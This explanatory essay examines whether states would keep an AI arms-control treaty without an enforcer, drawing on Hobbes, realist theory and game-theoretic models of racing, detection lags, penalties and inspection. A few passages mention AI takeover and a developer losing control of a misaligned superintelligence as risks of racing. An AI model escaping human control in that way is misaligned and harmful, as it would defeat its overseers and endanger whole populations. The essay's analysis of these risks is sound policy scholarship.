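# Would states keep an AI treaty that nobody could enforce by force?

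## The argument and its premises

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He was writing about people in a country with no government, where nobody can make anyone else keep a promise. Realist writers on international politics have applied his reasoning to states, which live with one another in much the same condition. Critics of AI arms control now apply it to a treaty that would restrict the most advanced AI. They argue that governments would sign the treaty and then keep developing such AI in secret, because no higher power could make them stop and each would suspect its rivals of doing the same.

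A treaty of this kind would limit large training runs (the long computations that set an AI system's internal numbers), concentrations of the specialised chips that perform them, and some research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted one. MIRI wants to halt AI development before it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A state might want to evade such a treaty because, according to a commentary from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, the forbidden systems could guarantee military and economic dominance.

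### Promises without an enforcer

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean that no authority above states can compel them, without implying disorder. Korab-Karpowicz's *Political Realism in International Relations*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the idea to Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In Thucydides' account, Athenian envoys tell the islanders of Melos that people settle questions by justice only when both sides are under equal compulsion. Korab-Karpowicz takes "equal compulsion" to mean subjection to a common lawgiver, which Athens and Melos did not have.

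Hobbes explained why promises fail where no power can enforce them. Suppose that two enemies agree to disarm, one today and the other next month. Whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after", and so puts himself at the other's mercy. In Hobbes's view, any reasonable suspicion then makes the agreement void. If a power over both parties is strong enough to compel them, that suspicion is no longer reasonable and the same agreement binds. Even where nobody has promised anything, a person who distrusts his neighbours does best to overpower them while he can, a policy that Hobbes called anticipation. He thought that rulers were always in this frame of mind, "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in the next kingdom.

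Modern theorists have separate names for these two problems. In a commitment problem, both sides would gain from a deal, but at least one cannot make its promise believable. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind.

A party reneges, or "defects" in game theory, when it breaks its commitment, openly or in secret. Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement, through inspections it has accepted or intelligence work it has not. Enforcement means penalizing a party that the others have found cheating. A treaty can have either one without the other, since inspectors might prove a violation that no government acts on, or governments might be ready to act on violations but never learn of them.

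A threat of enforcement deters only if it is credible, meaning the other side believes that the threatener, if defied, would rather carry out the threat than back down. A government's threat of war over a data centre is not credible if everyone can see that the government would rather accept the data centre than fight.

### The five premises

Hobbes supplies a general claim about promises. The case against an AI treaty joins it to several claims about AI and about great powers:

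1. No authority can compel states to keep a treaty.
2. A state that carried on in secret could win a large and lasting gain.
3. Its secret work could go unseen for long enough to matter.
4. Each state knows that its rivals reason this way, so even a state that would prefer mutual restraint hedges by keeping some forbidden work going.
5. Nobody would pay the price of punishing a great power.

The conclusion is that the parties would sign and carry on.

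Premise 1 restates anarchy, and scholars who think well of treaties accept it too. The weight falls on the other four.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes considers an early form of premise 2. A "fool" asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would bring a benefit so great that he could afterwards ignore "the power of other men". Writers on AI call a lead of that size, which would let its holder dominate all rivals, a decisive strategic advantage. Hobbes answered that breaking the covenant is a bad bet, because nobody survives a state of war alone and a known promise-breaker loses his allies. If he prospers anyway, it is because of other people's mistakes, which he had no right to count on. This is a good answer as long as the cheat needs allies, but in its most ambitious form, premise 2 is that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would not need them.

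A lead that complete may not be possible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists among its counterarguments that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power can cut its command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable its whole arsenal by some more exotic method would probably leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. A lead that didn't overcome nuclear deterrence could still bring large advantages in trade and conventional arms, but it would be less valuable, and other nuclear states could still retaliate against the state that held it.

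The gain from cheating also depends on who would control the winning system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely. If he is right, the state that wins the race dies along with everyone else. But the prediction that states will cheat depends on the gain that governments expect, and a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will be tempted even if there is nothing to gain.

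Premise 3 concerns the detection lag, the time between the start of cheating and its discovery. The danger of a given lag depends on how long a secret project needs to produce something its rivals can no longer counter. If the project needs five years and the others would notice it within two, they have three years to respond; if it needs eighteen months, the same two-year lag is fatal to the treaty. Faster AI development can therefore make the premise true even if the quality of inspection stays the same.

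With premise 4, the argument no longer depends on bad faith. According to LawAI's commentary, the United States and China would probably both be better off if they could call off the race and obtain the decisive systems at the same time, but coordination would remain difficult even if both recognised this. Neither government can fully see into the other's laboratories, so a small secret programme looks like a reasonable precaution. The rival's intelligence service cannot distinguish that precaution from cheating, which gives the rival a justification for a secret programme of its own.

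The suspicion is easy to find in print. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, assert that China favours international arms control on AI because Beijing "intends to cheat". They argue that the rule of law would make the United States more or less obey the treaty, while members of the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that China did not. This American reading of Chinese intentions may be wrong, but Premise 4 holds either way, because an American official who believes it will want a hedge, and a Chinese official who reads it will conclude that the Americans are probably preparing one.

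Premise 5 is about what happens after cheating is discovered. Hobbes's sovereign can punish because he is stronger than any subject, but a state enforcing a treaty may be no stronger than the state that broke it. If the offender has nuclear weapons and a large share of world trade, punishing it could hurt the punishers as much as it hurts the offender. The punishers would also have to share the burden, and each would prefer to leave it to the others, since every state benefits from a restored treaty whether or not it helped to restore it. A state considering cheating can foresee all this, so the threat of punishment is not credible.

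Premises 3 and 5 describe two separate ways a state could cheat without consequences: the others fail to notice in time, or they notice and do nothing. Either is enough, so a defender of the treaty has to answer both. Premise 4 depends heavily on premises 2 and 3, because a state has little reason to hedge against secret work that it could detect early or that would gain its rival little. Good verification would therefore both catch cheats and reassure states that never wanted to cheat but would otherwise have hedged out of fear.

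### A strong version and a weak version

This argument has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the parties would break an AI treaty whatever its terms, so governments would have no reason to negotiate one. In the weak version, the parties would comply only as far as they expected to lose more than they gained by cheating, so negotiators would need to write terms that create that expectation.

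*Leviathan* contains both versions. The line about the sword is the strong one. Two chapters earlier, Hobbes is more exact and gives the weak one, in which people perform their covenants because of "the terror of some punishment greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". The penalty has to exceed the gain, and by more if discovery is uncertain. If a cheat expects the others to catch him half the time and keeps his winnings either way, only a penalty more than twice as large as those winnings will deter him.

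Hobbes thought that only a state could supply such a penalty among individuals, but he also thought that some agreements between states were binding without one. He wrote that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one out of fear "is bound to keep it" unless some new and just cause of fear arises. He also held that fear voids a covenant only if it comes from something that happened after the parties made it, since anything that did not stop them from making the promise should not stop them from keeping it. On that reasoning, a government that signed an AI treaty knowing that the world has no sovereign could not later use that as an excuse for breaking it, and would need new evidence that the other side was cheating.

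Hobbes did not call for a world government. As Korab-Karpowicz points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes neither proposed a social contract among nations nor denied that international law exists; he expected states to obey it or ignore it as their interests required. He could tolerate anarchy between states because it does not necessarily make life insecure for the people inside them. That reason would no longer hold if a technology endangered every population at once, and Yudkowsky bases his demand for international law on such a danger.

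Later scholars have questioned more sharply whether anarchy leads states to break their promises. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observed that governments often commit to mutually beneficial actions even though no international sovereign will enforce the terms. He thought the puzzle was why cooperation emerges in some cases and not in others. Charles Lipson, in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984), likewise denied that the absence of Hobbes's "common power" rules out effective joint controls. If they are right, premise 1 alone cannot establish the strong version. Defenders of that version would have to use premises 2 and 3 to show that AI differs from the matters on which states do cooperate.

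The weak version risks explaining everything, because whether a treaty holds or fails, the outcome can be taken as proof of whether cheating was worthwhile. To say anything useful about AI, someone has to estimate before the outcome is known how much a state would gain by cheating, how likely it is to be caught in time, and what penalty it would face.

The weak version does not require an outside enforcer. Theorists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party keeps it because breaking it would make that party worse off. The harm may come from the other parties or from losing what the agreement provides.

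### Kinds of enforcement

"The treaty needs enforcement" and "the treaty needs military force" are separate claims, and the second does not follow from the first. The weak version says how large the cost of cheating must be. It leaves open what the cost consists of, and the other parties have a range to choose from:

| Kind of enforcement | What the other parties do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
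| Ending the deal | Declare the treaty void and resume the forbidden work themselves | They can still catch up |
| Exclusion | Refuse the cheat a place in alliances and other agreements | The cheat needs partners |
| Sanctions | Restrict its trade and its access to finance | The cheat relies on foreign markets |
| Denial of supplies | Withhold chips, chip-making machines or rented computing | They control the supply and the cheat has no stockpile |
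| Sabotage | Damage the project covertly, for example by cyberattack | They know where it is and can reach it |
| Attack | Destroy the data centre or chip plant by open military force | They will risk a war |

Hobbes's reply to the fool already relies on exclusion, which does not require an army. He argues that people who unite for their own defence will not knowingly admit someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive them.

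The mild measures at the top of the table tend to be the believable ones. A state loses little by ending the deal, and may even want to end it after learning that its rival has been cheating, so premise 5 does little to weaken the threat to end it. Premises 2 and 3 are the bigger problem for this threat. If the cheat has already built up a long lead, the other states regain their freedom to race when they are already losing. An attack could still stop the project at that stage, but a cheat that is a nuclear-armed great power has more reason to disbelieve a threat of attack than any other threat.

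Existing proposals draw on several rows of the table. According to the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the penalties in MIRI's draft treaty range from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. Yudkowsky wants signatories to state plainly in advance that they would destroy a rogue data centre with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed, so that nobody has to do it. His critics doubt that governments would carry out the threat.

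The measures also differ in whether they can prevent the gain from cheating. Sanctions and exclusion punish cheating but leave the secret project running. Denial, sabotage and attack can stop the project, or at least slow it down. Punishment may be enough to deter an ordinary violation. But if premise 2 is true in its most ambitious form, and the winner would gain lasting dominance over every rival, a government might accept years of sanctions to win. The other parties would then have to stop the project before it was finished.

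## Game theory: when a promise holds without an enforcer

Game theorists can express Hobbes's rule, that the penalty for a breach must exceed the gain, in numbers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) begin by setting out the view they oppose as a table of payoffs. That view is that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In the table, two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race.

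| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Suppose two states, A and B, must each choose whether to race or hold back without knowing what the other will do. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Signing a treaty doesn't change these payoffs, so if the states played only once and nobody could penalise them for racing, critics would be right that an AI treaty wouldn't hold.

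Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the order of the numbers matters much. Nobody has measured the payoffs of real governments. Calculations with these numbers can show how patience, detection and punishment trade off, but can't predict what a particular government will do.

### Repeating the game

States deal with each other for decades. Suppose that in every period, say every three months, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Suppose also that each holds back until it discovers that the other has raced, and then races forever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger.

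Whether it works depends on the detection lag, d, counted in periods, and on δ, the weight a government puts on the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 when it comes one period later and 0.81 when it comes two periods later.

A state that keeps the deal gets 3 every period. A state that cheats gets 4 until the other side finds out and 2 from then on. Cheating therefore gains it 1 per period for d periods and costs it 1 per period for ever after. In present value the gain is (1 − δ^d)/(1 − δ) and the loss is δ^d/(1 − δ). The loss is at least as large as the gain when

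δ^d ≥ 1/2.

With δ at 0.9, the left side is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the other government must discover the cheating within six periods. A less patient government, with δ at 0.8, would cheat unless it expected to be discovered within three periods. With δ at 0.95, discovery within thirteen periods would be enough to deter cheating.

This calculation includes no outside enforcer, and A, the victim, sacrifices nothing by retaliating. Once B is racing, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so A's threat to resume its own programme is credible even if premise 5 is true and no state would accept a loss to punish a great power.

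The result shows only that restraint can last. If both states expect a race, they will keep racing indefinitely, since neither can improve its position by stopping alone. Restraint also requires that the states not know which round is the last. In a known last round, both would race because there would be no later rounds in which breaking the deal could be punished. Expecting that, they would also race in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

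Cheating is also harder to deter because both states would be better off signing again after a breach, and a state that expects to be forgiven quickly has less to fear. With δ at 0.9 and a lag of three periods, the breakdown has to last at least five periods to deter cheating.

### When the cheat might win outright

So far, discovery has always cost the cheat something. Premise 2 is the claim that it might not, because the cheat could by then hold a lead that nobody can reverse. Let q be the chance of this, and suppose that a cheat with such a lead goes on getting 4 for ever. Restraint now requires

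δ^d(1 − q) ≥ 1/2.

If δ is 0.9 and the lag is three periods, δ^d is 0.729, and the condition fails once q exceeds about 0.31. A deal that would otherwise easily survive a three-period lag therefore collapses if governments think a secret project has a one-in-three chance of winning within that time.

Even this may overstate the treaty's strength, because 4 is a low value for lasting dominance. If a permanent lead were worth 10 per period, the deal would fail once q passed about 0.08. A longer lag also raises the chance of winning, because a secret project has more time to succeed. If the project has a 10% chance of securing the permanent lead in each period, the longest lag at which the deal holds falls from six periods to three, even with the lead still valued at 4.

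The parties can respond by adding a penalty. Let it cost a cheat that they catch before it wins c per period, on top of the loss of the deal. The condition becomes

δ^d(1 − q)(2 + c) ≥ 1.

With a three-period lag and q at 0.5, the penalty c must be about 0.74 per period. That is a little over a third of the 2 per period that the cheat would otherwise get from the open race after discovery. Enforcement adds this penalty to the threat of ending the deal, which is too weak on its own when the cheat has a fair chance of escaping the consequences.

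Sanctions or a refusal to sell chips could supply the penalty of 0.74 as well as an air strike could, provided that the other states would keep them up. So could the loss of a benefit. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, contains a model of a self-enforcing pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. According to the paper, competitors can sometimes reduce their risks this way. If a cheat loses a benefit worth 0.74 per period once it is caught, this affects its calculation in the same way as a fine of 0.74, as long as it would keep the benefit if it won outright.

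Penalties become impractical when a cheating state is likely to win. At q = 0.9, the penalty c would have to be about 11.7, nearly four times what a state gets from keeping the deal. Lowering q is then easier. If export controls reduced a secret project's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.3, states would keep the deal without any penalty. Sabotage could have the same effect.

### Fear without greed

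Premise 4 concerns a government that doesn't want to cheat but suspects that its rival will. The table describes this situation if racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4. Each state then prefers mutual restraint, worth 3, to every other outcome. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability p. Holding back is worth 3p to A, because A gets nothing if B races. Racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above 0.8. If A is 70% sure of B, it expects 2.1 from holding back and 2.35 from racing, so it races even though it thinks B will probably keep its word. B has the same doubts about A, so it races too.

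In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. If attackers have the advantage and all preparations look alike, even states that want only to be left alone will arm against each other. Outsiders cannot tell whether a secret AI laboratory is working on defence or attack.

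In an assurance game, A needs evidence about B more than it needs a way to hurt B. It also helps if misjudging B would do A less harm. If A could catch up well enough after holding back alone to get a payoff of 1 instead of 0, it would need to be only 67% sure that B would hold back too. A government with the chips and staff to restart quickly can therefore trust its rival on weaker evidence, although the rival may find those preparations alarming.

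Trust can decide the outcome even when two rational parties face the same risks. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each fear the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to ruin are both equilibria, meaning neither firm could do better by changing course alone. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

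### Promises about future strength

In Jervis's account, states may misread each other. James Fearon, another American political scientist, showed in 1995 that governments can go to war even if they understand each other perfectly. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that they sometimes fail to reach it partly because of the commitment problem.

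A state that is growing stronger might promise its neighbour that it will respect the present borders. Even if the promise is sincere, the state cannot bind its future government. Once the state is strong, it will do better by demanding more, and nobody will be able to hold it to the promise. The neighbour can foresee this and may decide to attack now, while it still has a chance of winning a war.

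Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply Fearon's reasoning to new technology, where rivals may attack to prevent a shift in power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) presents a model for AI in which State A tries to show that it would not use a decisive advantage to violate State B's sovereignty, hoping to keep B from starting a preventive war. A state with worse intentions would want to give the same impression, so a signal is convincing only if such a state would lose too much by copying it.

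A treaty that stops both states from acquiring the advantage avoids this difficulty. Each state makes a promise about what it is building now, so its rival can respond to a breach while still strong enough to do so. If the promise were instead about how the winner would behave, the loser could do nothing about a breach. The commitment problem returns if the treaty lets a secret project run for too long.

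### What happens inside a race

In the simple tables, a single number stands for everything that happens if both states race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race itself to find out how dangerous it would be. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

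A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The game is easiest to solve when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the gain and loss balance, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

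Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

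Less hostility makes the race much safer, and in these examples more competitors make it more dangerous. Openness about capabilities can also add to the danger, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues revised the model because real research involves luck. In their version, two states compete, and the one with the better performance is more likely to win, but not certain to. How much a lead helps depends on a quantity they call decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and a 99% chance if it is 50. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's chances of winning.

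They also found that the harm from openness depends on decisiveness. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax, while those that are nearly even take more risks. In the high-enmity case they plot, public knowledge makes states less safe when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. If the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, both states take less care, because some of the benefit of one state's caution goes to its rival.

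Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. They spent heavily and went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model, but the war also gave the Americans reasons to hurry that were unrelated to the narrower estimates.

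In both models, competitors can choose how careful to be but cannot agree to stay out of the race, so the results don't show that states would break such an agreement. The findings on openness are also not evidence against inspection. A race may become more reckless if a spy reports that a rival is two months behind, but an inspector who reports that the rival has no project removes a reason to race.

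### Is racing against a state's own interest?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing is too dangerous for the numbers in the opening table to be right. It accepts the assumptions of those who favor racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. On those assumptions, a rival would treat a project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack. The developer might also lose control of a system strong enough to defeat great powers' armies. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their own country. The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to race only if it expects the other to.

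They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the intended order clear.) A state with these payoffs should hold back even if it is only 11% sure that its rival will too. They therefore think imperfect verification could be enough and enforcement would hardly be necessary. But the threshold is this low because they value mutual restraint so highly. It was 80% in the assurance game where racing alone pays 2.5.

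Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar view in stages. They first argue that racing increases several catastrophic risks, including AI takeover, misuse and preventive war, and they lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1. This leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, because each state still does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the repeated game, though, states now lose more if the deal ends, so the condition for restraint loosens to δ^d ≥ 1/3. With δ at 0.9, a treaty could survive a lag of ten periods instead of six.

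Next they question whether the winner would dominate, since rivals might steal the leading system or sabotage the project, and a small lead might not be enough. They therefore reduce the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, and say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is still weakly dominant, because a state that races does just as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races.

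The trust dilemma appears only when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. A state then needs to be only 33% sure that its rival will hold back. The higher payoff is reasonable if a treaty brings joint work on safety and a lower risk of war, but a government that sees the treaty as only a pause has no reason to add the extra 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim that a state should hold back if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. They also give enforcement a larger role than Katzke and Futerman do, and expect that it would have to be very strong if a decisive advantage were at stake.

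In these tables the writers choose the payoffs, whereas Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, derive the incentives from the level of danger. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is intermediate, they might either race or keep pace with safety research. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research still is.

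Restraint is possible only if the danger outweighs what the firms gain by speeding up together. To rule out the race, the danger must also outweigh the larger gain one firm gets by speeding up while its rival's position stays the same. If the danger lies between these two thresholds, restraint survives only if hidden progress becomes visible soon enough, much as in the repeated game. Above the higher threshold, the firms can sustain restraint however long the progress stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking companies and say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

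If the danger is small enough, there may be no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each player gets 2 per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 if both develop it safely. Game theorists call this deadlock, because both players prefer the race. The game also has a risk of disaster that builds up over the rounds. Over the whole game, players who are always safe expect 59 each, while players who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is the better outcome only if the risk reaches about 13%. Two governments that thought the risk was lower than that would have no reason to want the treaty or keep it.

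The claim that racing is self-defeating is most vulnerable here, because governments act on the payoffs they perceive. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma because the danger of domination by a rival is immediate, while the danger from a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, lies in the future. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe how a government could choose to race despite knowing the risk. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will build. To change that decision, a treaty would have to lower the chance it sees of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

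Governments can also be badly wrong about their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. Given that belief, the United States responded sensibly by building up its own force quickly. By the time it learned in 1961 that it was actually ahead, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By 1965 it had more than a thousand.

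The opening table shows roughly how much two governments would have to agree on. If a catastrophe counts as 0, a government that sees a 40% chance of its own racing causing one values racing while the other holds back at 2.4, and prefers mutual restraint. A government that puts the chance at 5% values it at 3.8, and prefers it to mutual restraint. The preference changes at 25%. If one government's estimate is above that and the other's is below, the worried government cannot rely on the sceptical one to see that racing is against its own interest. It would have to rely on the sceptic expecting that cheating would be discovered early and end the deal.

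## Game theory: secret work and the cost of inspection

In the repeated game, the detection lag was fixed, but governments can shorten it by letting rivals inspect them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state can answer its rival's fear of secret cheating by giving it enough access to its territory to prove it isn't arming. Since both states would then save the cost of an arms race, Coe and Vaynman set out to explain why states so often refuse to agree to limit their weapons.

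### A model of secret arming

Their model has two states, A and B, which disagree about how to divide something worth 1 in every period, such as territory or influence. B can arm and A can't. Each period follows the same order:

1. A either offers B a share or takes costly action against it, which ends the bargaining.
2. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
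3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to spend k on arming, and A can't see the choice. The work succeeds with probability λ, and everyone learns of a success at once.
4. If the work fails, A receives evidence of the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if B has admitted monitoring.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the costly action can be an invasion, limited strikes, covert intervention, sanctions or a build-up of A's own arms, since each is costly to A and protects its power relative to B's. In a dispute over AI, A's decision to resume its own programme would also count.

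Suppose δ, the weight on the next period, is again 0.9, so the total value the two states can divide is 10. Before B has armed, conflict is worth 7 to A and 1 to B, so it destroys 2. Each period of arming lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success. Success raises the value of conflict to B from 1 to 7.

Without a deal, B arms, and A knows it will. If A tolerated this, B could expect about 2.8 from its programme, and the cost of the programme would reduce the total to about 9.5. That would leave A with about 6.7, so A does better to act first and take 7. If success were worth only 5 to B, A would have about 7.6 left and would tolerate the arming.

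In a deal, B promises not to arm and A gives it better terms in return. If A catches B arming, both go back to what they would have done without a deal. Such a deal is possible without inspectors only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. W is the value of conflict to B once it has armed, and V, which is 1 in the example, is what B gets if A catches and punishes it. B gains W − V only if the work succeeds, but it loses k either way.

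The left side is what B risks. S is the surplus of 2 that conflict would destroy and the deal saves. A can use it to reward B for complying. The expression in square brackets is the chance that B loses the reward, either because the arming succeeds and becomes known or because it fails and A finds out.

The table gives the lowest detection chance that deters B from cheating, for two speeds of secret work and two sizes of prize. The last column shows how often a state that kept cheating at that level of detection would finish the work before its rival caught it.

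| Chance of success per period (λ) | Value of success to B (W) | Detection chance needed per period (τ) | Cheat finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 16% | 41% |
| 10% | 9 | 27% | 29% |
| 20% | 7 | 43% | 37% |
| 20% | 9 | 68% | 27% |

Faster secret progress and a bigger prize both require closer monitoring, as premises 2 and 3 would suggest. But the required chance of detection is well below 100% in every row. With slow work and the smaller prize, B keeps the deal even though a determined attempt to cheat would have a 41% chance of going undetected. B can get up to 3 by complying, and cheating is worth no more than that after accounting for the cost of the work and the wait for a result.

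The required chance of detection also depends on how bad conflict would be. Suppose conflict is worth 5 to A instead of 7, so it destroys 4 instead of 2. A can then offer B a larger reward, and in the hardest case, with λ at 20% and W at 9, the required chance of detection falls from 68% to about 22%. A race that both governments consider ruinous is therefore easier to prevent with poor intelligence than one that only wastes money.

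### If inspectors learned nothing else

If A's own intelligence can't raise τ to the required level, B can raise it by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, the two states could always make a deal, however great B's temptation and even if A's response to cheating would be slow and ineffective.

If inspection is perfect, A knows immediately when B starts to arm and responds as quickly as it would have without a deal. The deal therefore gives B no military advantage, and until B breaks it, both sides save the cost of arming and of responding to it. In practice, inspection doesn't need to be perfect, because B prefers the deal to conflict and so has something to lose by breaking it.

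In Coe and Vaynman's model, a decisive prize and the lack of a good response don't prevent a deal unless something also stops B from allowing inspections. This counts against the case for expecting an AI treaty to fail, which treats those two conditions as reasons to think that states will cheat.

The result depends on how soon A can begin to respond. A period here is the time A needs to learn of a breach and start acting on it. Coe and Vaynman assume that each period is short, so B is unlikely to complete much arming within one. With W at 9 and λ above about 26%, even inspectors who were certain to catch B couldn't save the deal in the example, because B would too often succeed before A could respond. If secret AI work could produce a decisive system in a few months, yearly inspections would be too slow, however thorough. Continuous monitoring might still be fast enough.

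### What the inspectors see

Inspectors usually learn more than whether a state is complying with the treaty. A team that searches a military base for forbidden weapons also finds out how the base is laid out and how well it is defended. Some of the inspectors may be spies who use their visits to recruit sources or choose targets. Inspection can therefore improve the inspecting state's prospects in a conflict with the state it inspects.

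This gives rise to a second condition, which applies only to deals with inspections:

1 + δW′ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 10.

W′ is the value of conflict to A after its inspectors have been inside B. The other symbols keep their meanings, V is still 1, and the two states have a total of 10 to divide. The condition arises because B can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth about 2.5 to B in the hardest case in the table. The deal must leave B at least that much, so it can leave A no more than about 7.5. If what the inspectors learned would raise W′ above 7.5, A would rather use the information than keep the deal.

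A's value from conflict was already 7 before any inspection, so the deal can hold only if the leak is small. In the easiest case in the table, A's value could rise to about 8.5 before the deal failed. Speed and a large prize therefore increase the inspection that A needs and reduce the exposure that B can accept. The leak also raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If the inspectors' findings shift 0.5 of the value of conflict from B to A, that chance rises from 68% to about 74% in the hardest case.

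Monitoring must be close enough to show A that B is complying, but not so close that A could exploit what it sees. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If A needs more monitoring than B can safely allow, no deal is possible.

When a treaty fails for this reason, the commitment problem lies with the inspecting state, which can't credibly promise not to use what it learns. B may refuse inspection even if it has no wish to cheat, and A is likely to take the refusal as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman explain much of the conflict over Iraq's weapons before 2003 this way. In their account, the trade-off also prevented limits on air and ground forces between the world wars. The naval treaties of those years and the SALT I limits on long-range missiles avoided it because states could check compliance with spies or satellites instead of inspections. The INF Treaty, which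 banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, became possible after negotiators designed less revealing inspections.

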